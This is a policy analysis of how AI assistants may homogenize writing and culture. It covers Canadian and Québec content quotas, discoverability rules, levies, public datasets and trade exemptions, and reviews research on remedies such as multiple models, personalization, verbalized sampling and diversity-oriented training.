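Officials can find out where a singer lives and who wrote the song. They would find it much harder to say which country a paragraph comes from when an American company trained the model on text from many countries and a user in Lyon supplied the facts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association told Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, that working out the nationality of AI output is impractical (CRTC, *The Path Forward*, 2025). The association represents technology companies that would rather avoid a rule based on nationality, but it is right that the nationality of AI output is hard to determine.

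Radio broadcasts are public, so anyone can listen and check whether a station meets a quota for French songs. To check a quota on an AI assistant, a regulator would have to read people's conversations or make the company classify them, including requests for help with a divorce or a medical worry.

Finally, an assistant's user is partly the author, whereas listeners don't rewrite the songs they hear. Two people can turn the same suggestion into quite different essays, or different suggestions into the same conventional essay. A quota on what the assistant writes might therefore have little effect on what people publish, and a quota on what they publish would restrict their own speech.

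These differences mostly disappear when someone asks an assistant to recommend existing works. A list of five films has five places to fill, and officials can identify who made each one.

### Quotas on output

Canada has gone further than most countries in deciding how a content rule should treat AI. Under its existing system, a film or television production usually needs at least six out of ten points to count as Canadian, and it earns points when Canadians do key creative jobs such as writing or directing. In November 2025 the CRTC decided that humans must fill those jobs. They may use AI as a tool but should keep creative control. The Independent Broadcast Group had argued for a looser rule, in which AI material would not affect a production's status if the people using the tool were Canadian. Pelmorex, a weather broadcaster, wanted content with its AI-assisted avatar to count as Canadian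 when its Canadian staff had produced it.

The decision sets a principle without a detailed test, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) points out. The principle should stop a producer from claiming a writer's point for a script that no human wrote. But a rule about who holds the writer's job doesn't show who thought of the plot, so ten Canadian screenwriters could take the same plot from a model, write their own dialogue and all earn the point.

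Québec's discoverability law, *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (Québec Official Publisher, 2025), lets the government set a minimum amount or share of French-language content for digital platforms. The quota can cover works originally in French, works available in a French version, or both. *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes* (Plante, 2026) reports that during the 2026 election campaign, the Parti Québécois promised a French-language share of 30% on large platforms.

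AI makes a quota for French versions easier to evade. A streaming service could meet it by having a model dub its American catalogue, without adding anything made in French. Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026), a committee advising Québec's culture minister, foresaw part of this problem in *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA*. They note that AI can now translate, dub, and generate voices and accents, so it is hard to define protected works by language alone. They would also consider where the creators come from, where they made the work and how it relates to French-speaking culture. These criteria would exclude the dubbed catalogue, but officials would again have to judge how much a work belongs to a culture.

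A quota on generated works themselves would lead to a worse version of Britain's quota quickies, the cheap films made to meet a film quota. Those films still needed a studio and actors, while a model can write 6,000 stories overnight that meet a language test but that nobody will read.

A government could instead ignore origin and require variety directly, for example by requiring a model's answers to the same story request to have a mean cosine similarity below 0.6. This would at least target homogenization, but a company could lower the score by changing names, settings and lengths while keeping the same plot. Officials would also have to decide which requests should get varied answers, since a question like the date of the French Revolution should not. A legal limit would also make similarity scores less useful to researchers, because companies would then have a reason to manipulate them.

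### Prominence in recommendations

A prominence rule is meant to influence what people notice without removing anything. Under Québec's law, a work is discoverable if it is online and people can easily come across it, especially when they aren't looking for it. The law applies to services that offer video, music or other audio, to platforms that give access to those services, and to makers of televisions and connected devices. The government can extend it by regulation to other services that give access to cultural content online, so a chatbot that recommends songs could come under the law without a new vote in the legislature.

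Quebec's law still needs regulations before it can take effect (Fasken, *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate Discoverability of French-Language Cultural Content*, 2026). In June 2026, Beaudoin and colleagues were urging the government to adopt them quickly. The law firm Cassels expected the law to face legal scrutiny (*Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio*, 2025), and Geist considers it unconstitutional. At the federal level, Beaudoin and colleagues complain that the CRTC has so far preferred principles and expectations about discoverability to binding duties with penalties.

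For an assistant, the rule might require at least one film originally in French among five suggestions when someone in Québec asks for a film. A regulator could check this by asking the question from many new accounts, without seeing any real user's conversation. An assistant might comply by naming the same few famous films every time, just as French radio stations repeated a few hits. The regulator could easily copy France's cap on repetition. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 French recommendations in a test and ten titles account for 900 of them. If the cap lets those ten supply at most half of the total, only 500 of their mentions count, along with the 100 mentions of other titles. The assistant gets credit for 600 recommendations and has to recommend a wider range of films to get more.

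Personalization would make cheating harder to detect. A company could follow the rule on new accounts but drop the French film for people who have never watched one. Aggregate data on what real users saw would reveal this without identifying anyone.

Québec's law also allows a platform to agree on substitute measures with the minister for up to four years, if they achieve the law's aims at least as well. This may suit AI companies better than fixed rules on lists. A company could pay for better data on French-language works so that its assistant's answers cover more than the famous ones. Beaudoin and colleagues warn that such agreements could allow weak compromises. The fines that back them are also small for a large company. Fasken puts the fine for defying a minister's order at $30,000 to $300,000, although the law also provides for administrative penalties.

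Beaudoin and colleagues support the law, but they write that a strategy built mainly around discoverability risks becoming insufficient and partly obsolete now that anyone can generate works cheaply. They are mainly concerned with synthetic content that competes with human work, but discoverability also does little for people who ask an assistant for a plot.

### Levies and subsidies

Canadian cable companies long helped pay for Canadian programmes. The CRTC extended this idea to online services with more than $25 million a year in Canadian broadcasting revenue, and later decided to raise large platforms' contribution from 5% to 15%. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, the heritage minister, Marc Miller, asked the CRTC on 3 June 2026 to cancel the increase, while a court challenge to the contributions was under way. *Nouvel affront libéral à la culture québécoise* (Doyon, 2026) reports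 that in October the MP Louis Plamondon accused the government of refusing to commit to restoring the payments.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a charge on what companies earn from assistants in a country. At 5%, a company earning $400 million there would pay $20 million. *The Risks of “Cultural Invisibility” in the Age of AI* (Crismani, 2025) argues that part of what companies earn from AI output should go back to culture, since models depend on cultural works. The German Commission for UNESCO points to France, where taxes on large technology companies help finance a cultural fund that also pays for training. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that Québec tax internet access, connected devices or platforms and put the money into a new media fund. They think the province has the power to do this if the measure is a genuine tax and not disguised telecommunications regulation. The federal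 government seems less interested. The CDEC (2026), Canada's coalition of cultural organizations, complains that culture is barely present in the national AI strategy of June 2026.

A company could reduce a tax on its assistant's revenue by bundling the assistant with office software and assigning most of the revenue to the software. A free assistant may earn almost nothing that officials can identify. Taxing internet access avoids both problems, but people who never use an assistant would also pay.

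The policy also depends on how the money is spent. A film fund could still pay for many similar films if its applicants took their plots from the same assistant, and it could rarely prove where an idea came from. It could, however, compare proposals and favour good ones that were unlike the rest. Jo and Raghavan's experiments give some reason to expect applicants to respond, although rewarding originality did not restore all the variety of unassisted work. A fund would also influence only its applicants, and not, for example, an office worker who asks an assistant for help with a report.

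### Public datasets and assistants

Public broadcasters make programmes that a commercial station might not. A government could similarly provide the training text, the model or the whole assistant for AI. Québec has given its national library and archives, BAnQ, the job of creating a public bank of cultural data in French and Indigenous languages for AI developers. The Council of Europe's non-binding *Guidelines given the latest technological developments, such as AI* (2024) suggest that governments support AI systems based on openly licensed content as an alternative to the large companies' systems. The German Commission for UNESCO warns that the dominant systems reinforce a "monoculture" and wants incentives for countries to produce their own datasets and language models.

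A data bank could improve the assistants people already use, though preference tuning might still favour the same few plots. With a public assistant, a government could also choose how the tool helps, for example by having it ask for the user's own plan before offering ideas.

Getting people to use a public assistant would be difficult. Beaudoin and colleagues cite a working group's finding that Québec children aged 2 to 11 spend just 0.6% of their streaming time on Québec platforms, and those aged 12 to 17 spend 0.3%. Schools could require a public assistant for homework, but students could still use ChatGPT at home.

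A popular national assistant could also make its users' writing more alike. Suppose two communities of equal size average 0 and 6 on some feature of style, with a variance of 4 within each. The overall mean is 3, so the variance of the community means is 9 and the total variance is 13.

Suppose an assistant moves every writer part of the way towards its own style, far enough to halve the variance within each community. Each writer then ends up at about 71% of their original distance from the assistant's style, because 0.71² is about one half. A single shared assistant with a style of 3 moves the community averages from 0 and 6 to 0.9 and 5.1. Two national assistants with styles of 0 and 6 leave the averages unchanged.

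| | No assistant | One shared assistant | Two national assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community averages | 0 and 6 | 0.9 and 5.1 | 0 and 6 |
| Variance within each community | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance between communities | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Total variance | 13 | 6.5 | 11 |

The national assistants preserve far more of the total variance, and all of the difference between the communities. But someone who reads only their own neighbours loses the same amount of variety in both cases. If the national assistants halve the variance within each community two more times, it falls to 0.5, an eighth of its original value, while the total is still 9.5, or 73% of the original. A minister who looked only at the total, or at the difference between the communities, could miss this loss and call the policy a success.

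This example favours national assistants because it assumes their styles differ. If both governments adapted the same foreign model and changed little except the language, the result could be close to that of one shared assistant.

The Council of Europe's guidelines also recommend using competition law to foster cultural diversity. Preventing one company from controlling the market would help local assistants survive, but it would increase variety only if competing assistants gave different answers.

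### Trade exemptions

A cultural exemption from a trade agreement leaves a government free to act but doesn't itself make anyone's writing more varied. With an exemption, a government could later require local recommendations, tax AI assistants or subsidize a domestic one without breaking a promise to open its market. Beaudoin and colleagues want Canada to protect its cultural exemption in the talks on the North American trade agreement and to keep the same freedom in any future commitments on digital trade. They also want Québec to appoint its own representatives to such talks.

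Negotiators would have to decide whether an assistant counts as culture, since the same product writes songs, tax letters and computer code. If a trade agreement treats it as a computer service, an exemption for cultural industries may not cover it, and the company has a strong incentive to argue for that classification. Canada faced a similar problem in the magazine case, where it called its tax a measure on advertising services and the judges applied the rules on goods as well. A government that wants room to regulate assistants would do better to name the measures it wants to keep, such as recommendation rules and public datasets, than to rely on the word "culture".

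A legal exemption also doesn't remove political pressure. Canada gave up its digital services tax under pressure from the United States, so Beaudoin and colleagues doubt it will keep its cultural policies when other economic interests are at stake. A levy on American AI companies would probably meet the same opposition.

### Independent monitoring

A government needs monitoring to tell whether any of the other tools is working, though monitoring would not itself change what an assistant writes. Québec's law requires the minister to track the presence, discoverability and consumption of French-language content online and to publish a report at least every three years. Platforms must hand over the non-personal information the minister needs. But the public has no right of access to the documents containing that information, so outside researchers could not check the minister's conclusions against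 the raw data.

Three years is also long enough that a report could describe models that companies had already replaced. A statistical office could instead test assistants every few months. It might send 200 open-ended requests in each of 12 languages and collect 50 answers to each, or 120,000 answers per assistant. It would compare answers of similar length within and across languages to see, for example, whether French answers were becoming more like each other and more like English ones. A matched set of answers from people would show how much variety to expect.

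The Council of Europe's guidelines suggest that AI systems include monitoring to reduce cultural bias. This leaves much of the work to the companies, so outside tests would still be needed. Crismani criticizes existing rules for lacking assessments of AI's impact on culture and describes the EU's AI Act as largely neutral between sectors. The Act does mention culture in a passage on systems that infer emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures. That concern is about accuracy, but a model can be accurate about every culture and still give all its users the same idea.

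Québec's language charter comes closer to a rule on how well a model performs. As Beaudoin and colleagues explain, businesses that serve Québec through a website or digital interface must offer a French version on terms at least as good as those for other languages. If courts or legislators applied that standard to the quality of an assistant's answers, a tester could give the assistant the same 500 tasks in both languages. A model that completed 90% of them in English and 81% in French would not meet the standard. Closing that gap would be worthwhile and would remove one reason for people to switch to English, but it would not guarantee them a wider choice of story plots.

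Companies might recognize the test requests and give unusually varied answers to them. The office could change its requests each time, keep some secret and use ordinary accounts. It would also need samples of what people finally write, collected with their consent, because the variety of a model's answers is a poor guide to the variety of its users' work.

### Rules on output and freedom of speech

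A rule on an assistant's output can reach further into private life than a broadcast quota does. If a law required assistants to reflect national culture, the government would influence how a citizen drafts a letter to a newspaper or a complaint about a minister. In the experiments with biased autocomplete, people's opinions moved towards the tool's position, and warnings didn't prevent this. A government that could choose that position could persuade people in a way most of them would hardly notice.

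Some proposals would already let officials make this kind of judgment. UNESCO's draft guidelines encourage AI companies to identify synthetic content that "diminishes the quality of information and affects democratic processes", and the IFCCD wants governments to require companies to do so. A rule to label all AI-made video would be fairly neutral, but whoever decides which content diminishes the quality of information could apply that description to criticism of the government.

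The dispute over artists' use of AI also bears on users' freedom. The IFCCD argues that international law contains no right to use AI in creative work, and that if UNESCO keeps the clause recognizing one, it should at least remove the references to artistic freedom. It adds that copyright already protects creators, who can use tools without a new right. That may be enough for a novelist with a publisher, but it offers little to someone who needs an assistant's help to write in a second language and whose government wants to limit what the assistant may suggest.

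Defenders of regulation can reply that an unregulated assistant isn't neutral either. A few companies already decide what assistants suggest. X told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, for example, and this seems to have tilted its comments on abortion. But users can leave a company more easily than a country, and a company can't fine or imprison them. Private influence is a good reason to make companies disclose their instructions and let outsiders test their models, but a much weaker reason to let a ministry write those instructions.

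Most cultural policy tools don't require officials to read or control what people write. Canada's Broadcasting Act covers broadcasting services but not the people who create content, so the CRTC can't impose requirements on creators directly. Legislators could likewise regulate AI companies but not their users. Officials can check whether a list of films includes a French one. They can also collect a levy, fund a dataset or send test requests without reading private conversations or approving opinions. They couldn't enforce a quota on essays or political arguments without doing one or the other, which is a strong reason not to set such a quota.

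Rules that promote variety without favouring a side are harder to judge. One example is a duty to offer several arguments when someone asks about a political question. Vuk and colleagues' chatroom bot shows that this can widen a discussion. But the researchers drew the bot's list of arguments from a survey of experts, and under a legal duty somebody would have to approve the list. A government could leave out the arguments it feared most. An independent body could publish its list and let anyone propose additions, and users could turn the feature off. Even then, it would be safer to test whether the feature helps, with companies or schools that choose to adopt it, before any government makes it compulsory.

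## Would more models, personal models or different training preserve variety?

Companies and users don't have to wait for a law to use more models, fit an AI assistant to each person, or change how a model is trained or how it presents its answers. Some of these changes preserve variety in theory, and a few seem to have helped in short experiments. The gains so far are small or uncertain, and nobody has tested the changes on large numbers of people over several months.

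### When differences in style survive

Thejaswi and colleagues offer a theory of which kinds of assistant leave room for individual style. They describe a style as a probability distribution over features such as word choices and sentence constructions. Someone who writes "but" 70% of the time and "however" 30% of the time has the distribution (0.7, 0.3) on that choice. The assistant has a distribution of its own, and each time a writer uses it,

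new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style].

Here α is how fast the writer adapts, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform to the assistant. The theory has three cases, which are easiest to compare when everyone feels the same pressure.

**If everyone shares a fixed assistant**, each writer settles at a mixture of their preferred style and the assistant's. The difference between any two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. If λ is 0.6, two people who would choose "however" 10% and 60% of the time end up 20 percentage points apart instead of 50. Writers all end up with the same style only if λ is 1 or they all preferred the same style to begin with.

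With **a shared assistant that learns from its users**, the developer keeps retraining the assistant on what people write, so it moves towards their average preferred style. The writers' own preferences determine the style they converge on, but their writing ends up exactly as similar as with the fixed assistant.

**A personal assistant for each writer.** Everyone starts with the same assistant, but each copy then learns partly from its user's text and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the weight on the user's own text, the share of the original difference that survives is

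(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ).

The table shows the results when λ is 0.6. The last column measures variety by squared distances, which fall faster than the distances themselves.

| Assistant | Difference that survives | Variety that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, fixed or updated | 40% | 16% |
| Personal, learning half from its user (ρ = 0.5) | 57% | 33% |
| Personal, learning only from its user (ρ = 1) | 100% | 100% |

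The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because an assistant that learns only from its user ends up writing in that user's preferred style and no longer provides the shared conventions that make text easy for strangers to follow. The theory also assumes that preferred styles never change. If people come to like the assistant's prose, even personal assistants could make them more alike, since all the copies start out the same. The theory covers only style, so two writers could keep their own voices while making the same argument.

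Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform. Suppose each writer gives a weight of 3 to matching the norm, 1 to keeping their own style and 1 to standing out from others. Writers then go two-thirds of the way to the norm, although halfway would be best for the group, and they keep only 44% of the variety they would have had at halfway. Refusing the assistant doesn't fully protect anyone, because a writer who values contrast with others loses some of it whenever the others conform.

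### Competition between people who use AI

Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that competition can instead encourage variety. His main example is the word game Scattergories, in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. "Salmon" is the obvious choice, so "snapper" may be a better answer.

In his theory, everyone who uses the same tool for the same purpose gets the same ranking of possible answers. Users can make the less likely answers more common, but they can't change the order. Suppose two people choose between an answer worth 3 and one worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one.

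| How they choose | Chance that each gives the better answer | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the competitor | 100% | 3.0 |
| Doing the best for themselves | 80% | 3.6 |
| Doing the best for both together | 60% | 3.8 |

Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. People's answers become more varied when there are more competitors or a larger penalty for duplicates, but they remain less varied than would be best for everyone. He also had language models play Scattergories and found that the best model depended on how much competition there was. A weaker model could still attract users by giving answers that the leading model's users didn't have. Competition among users could therefore reward companies for making their models different.

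Raghavan concludes that homogenization is "unlikely to persist in competitive markets". That seems too optimistic even for creative work, because bonuses for originality in his later experiments with Jo restored only part of the lost variety. Much other writing has no competitive market. In one of his examples, teachers have no reason to avoid setting the same homework as each other until someone publishes the solutions. Developers also try to make a model give the same answer however a user words the question, which makes it more reliable but leaves competing users less room to differ.

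### What a second supplier adds

Switching to another company's model mostly changes the wording and layout of an answer, according to Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They compared 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended requests on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

similarity = (distance between random answers − distance between models) ÷ (distance between random answers − distance within a model).

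A score of 1 means that switching models changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. A score of 0 means that two models' answers to the same request differ as much as answers chosen at random, which usually respond to different requests.

| Feature of the answer | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Meaning, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
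| Shared wording | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.24 |
| Standard opening phrases | 0.12 |

The top row probably overstates the similarity. When people rated how similar two answers were in meaning, their ratings agreed better with the sentence-by-sentence measure than with embeddings of the whole answer. But even the sentence-by-sentence measure suggests that a second supplier adds much less variety in ideas than in phrasing.

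Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's answers became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models' answers grew further apart on 14 of 21. Overall meaning still converged, as Patel and colleagues had found. Asking the same model again is therefore becoming a worse way to get different wording, and switching models a better one.

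Pooling several models' answers tests more directly whether using more models preserves variety in arguments. When Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays on the New York Times debates, a single model covered 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Five models together covered 73.9%. If each model had missed arguments independently, five would have covered about 97%, and two would have covered 77%. So the five models together covered slightly less than two independent models would have, and they were weakest on arguments that only one person had made.

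Pooled essays also take time to read. Together, the five models wrote about 27 essays per debate, and few people would read them all. A program could summarize them, but it might drop the rarest arguments, which are the main reason for pooling.

### National and regional models

A model from another country might differ more, and public institutions have backed several such models, including Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. But the published tests mostly measure how well these models know a language or culture. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes tests that native speakers of Southeast Asian languages helped design, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model does best, relative to its peers, on multilingual tasks. These results don't measure variety, though they are useful to speakers of neglected languages.

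National models don't always do best on questions about their own countries, either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from school, citizenship and civil service exams, among other sources. GPT-4o answered 88% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 72% for Korea's HyperClovaX, and it beat a Thai model on Thai questions by 27 percentage points. On Chinese questions, Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 85% and GPT-4o 82%. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores show only that a model from a local developer won't necessarily answer local questions better.

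Values are a better test of distinctness than exam questions, because people can reasonably disagree about values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The models' country of origin made a small difference on one survey, about a tenth the size of the overall lean towards American answers, and no detectable difference on the other. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

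Surveys with fixed answers may miss differences that appear in longer text. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Karinshak and colleagues, who analysed open-ended answers and found that Chinese and American models each reflected some of their own culture's values. National models may therefore add some variety between countries, but nobody has measured well how much of it reaches their users' writing.

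Regional models may do little to preserve variety within a country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling models to play members of a culture brought their values closer to those of real people, but a substantial gap remained, even for regional models. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones. On one measure, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures did (0.306 compared with 0.354), so even a model that matched the national average perfectly would leave out much of the variation between groups.

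Users can also tell an ordinary assistant where they live. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) finds that stating the user's country changed three models' answers more than writing in the local language did. Stating a country is much cheaper than building a national model, but it may produce stereotypes. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the simulated people's values were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to the participants' own values.

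### Assistants that know their users

An assistant that knows the individual user could avoid national stereotypes. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) asked 331 people with relevant work experience to write an advertising campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown meat. Everyone first took tests of personality, mood, intelligence and creativity, and an AI interviewed them about their work. Some then worked with an assistant that had a summary of all this information, some with one that had part of it, and the rest with a generic assistant.

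Full personalization raised the campaigns' quality by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, but it did not make them more distinctive on average. The researchers measured distinctiveness by how little each campaign resembled the average one.

| Who wrote the campaign | Average distinctiveness |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 |
| Person with generic assistant | 53.7 |
| Person with partly personalized assistant | 56.5 |
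| Person with fully personalized assistant | 52.3 |

Involving a person made far more difference than personalization. The differences among the three assisted groups could easily be due to chance. Kelley and colleagues emphasize the best third of campaigns, where full personalization raised distinctiveness by 20.5 points. This result would matter if companies ran only their best campaigns, but personalization also affected which campaigns reached the best third, so the comparison is no longer randomized. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether a personal assistant preserves the variety of unassisted work.

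The loss of privacy is considerable. Kelley and colleagues warn that profiles like these could be used to identify, manipulate or discriminate against people, and that a very personal assistant might confine its users to their existing views. An assistant that learned only from a writer's earlier drafts would need less sensitive information and would be closer to the one in Thejaswi and colleagues' theory. This experiment did not test such an assistant.

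### Two assistants with different jobs

Another option is to give each person more than one AI assistant. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked 247 people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some used either Claude or ChatGPT as a general assistant, and some used both at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. The researchers then extracted the main ideas from each essay and compared them across writers.

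| Help | Similarity of ideas | Gain in quality (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | +0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one AI assistant than with none. With two, they were about as varied as without AI, but the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The writers with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often, and one complained that suggestions from both made it harder to focus.

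Some of the people with a single assistant had Claude and others had ChatGPT, yet their ideas were still more alike than those of people working alone. Splitting a population between two suppliers was therefore not enough to prevent convergence. If the pair really did better, the reason may be the specialized roles and not the second company. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

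One model could also play several roles, which would be cheaper. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing users several AI characters side by side, each with its own perspective. They note that researchers have mostly evaluated such ideas with automatic scores or expert judgments rather than tests with real users. Characters that run on the same model may also leave out the same arguments, even when they seem to disagree.

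### Lists with probabilities

A simpler remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed to counter typicality bias, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The method needs no new training. It relies on the fact that tuned models can often describe a range of answers even though they keep giving the same one when asked to choose.

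Suppose the model gives its five jokes probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%. If everyone receives the same list and a program draws from it, two users get the same joke about 25% of the time, compared with 100% if the model always gave the most probable joke. But if users choose for themselves and 70% prefer the same joke, the chance rises to at least 49%. This may be one reason why a choice of up to five ideas added so little variety in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. A random draw preserves more variety, but it sometimes gives people an answer they like less, and if everyone receives the same list, the whole population still has only five jokes.

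Turning up a model's randomness is less reliable. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) finds that the usual methods often fail to recover meaningful variety, and cautions that a varied set of answers is of little use if many of them are bad.

### Different training

Developers could instead train a model to give more varied answers. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that reward a model for rare answers, or for answers that differ in wording or meaning. It also notes that, for reasoning and coding problems, adding more solutions to the training data is not enough if the model still learns to prefer one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety makes answers random and unhelpful.

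The kind of variety developers reward also matters. Qiu and colleagues examined two models at successive stages of training after the first. The later stages generally made the models' answers more alike in meaning, but made some features of wording and layout more distinct and others less so. A reward for unusual wording could therefore produce more colourful versions of the same idea. Even a reward for unusual ideas would not make two users' work differ if the model gave both the same unusual idea.

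### Showing users the common answer

Writers can avoid an obvious idea more easily if they know which ideas are obvious to the model. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built a tool that generates 12 answers to a request and places them on a map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. A slider then makes the next answer move away from that cluster. The tool does this partly by comparing a larger model with a smaller one:

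adjusted score of a word = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score.

Suppose the larger model scores two next words at 5 and 4, and the smaller one scores them at 4 and 2. If λ is 0.6, the adjusted scores are 2.6 and 2.8, so the less obvious word ranks higher. The tool also penalizes phrases that recur in the 12 answers and rules out words to which the larger model gives a very low probability.

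Khan and Wester report that the strong setting increased "semantic diversity", measured as distance from the common answer, by 85% to 167%. For creative requests, that distance rose from 0.27 to 0.50, while the average difference among the new answers rose by only about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.49. The difference among answers is more relevant to collective diversity, because everyone could move away from the same cliché to the same alternative. The new answers also scored lower on relevance to the request, at 0.48 instead of 0.56.

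Sixteen people rated the strong setting's answers as more useful and coherent than ordinary ones, but they were judging finished answers, not writing with the tool. Before anyone explained the map, only four understood that the yellow zone marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. A writer who made that mistake might aim for clichéd answers, so the map needs a plain label such as "many people will get this".

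### Comparing the remedies fairly

These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't rank the remedies. A trial could rank them by giving each remedy to many separate groups of people and comparing their finished work with that of groups using one ordinary assistant. It should also test one model in two roles and two companies' models in the same role, to show whether the gain comes from the roles or the suppliers. If one model in two roles worked as well as Kumar and colleagues' pair, a single company could provide the benefit, and adding suppliers would matter less for variety.

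The trial would need to be larger than the experiments so far. If the difference between Kumar and colleagues' single and paired assistants is as large as they measured, a repeat of their experiment would need about 570 writers, instead of 247, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial over several months would need more, since some people would stop using the extra feature. The number who stop is also an important result, because the feature will preserve little variety at scale if people don't keep using it.

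Researchers should also ask strangers to explain what the texts mean. If personal assistants kept styles distinct but made reports harder for colleagues to understand, people might reasonably prefer a shared style at work and a personal one in fiction. Comparing a personal assistant that sees only a writer's drafts with one that has a full psychological profile would show whether the more intrusive version adds any variety.
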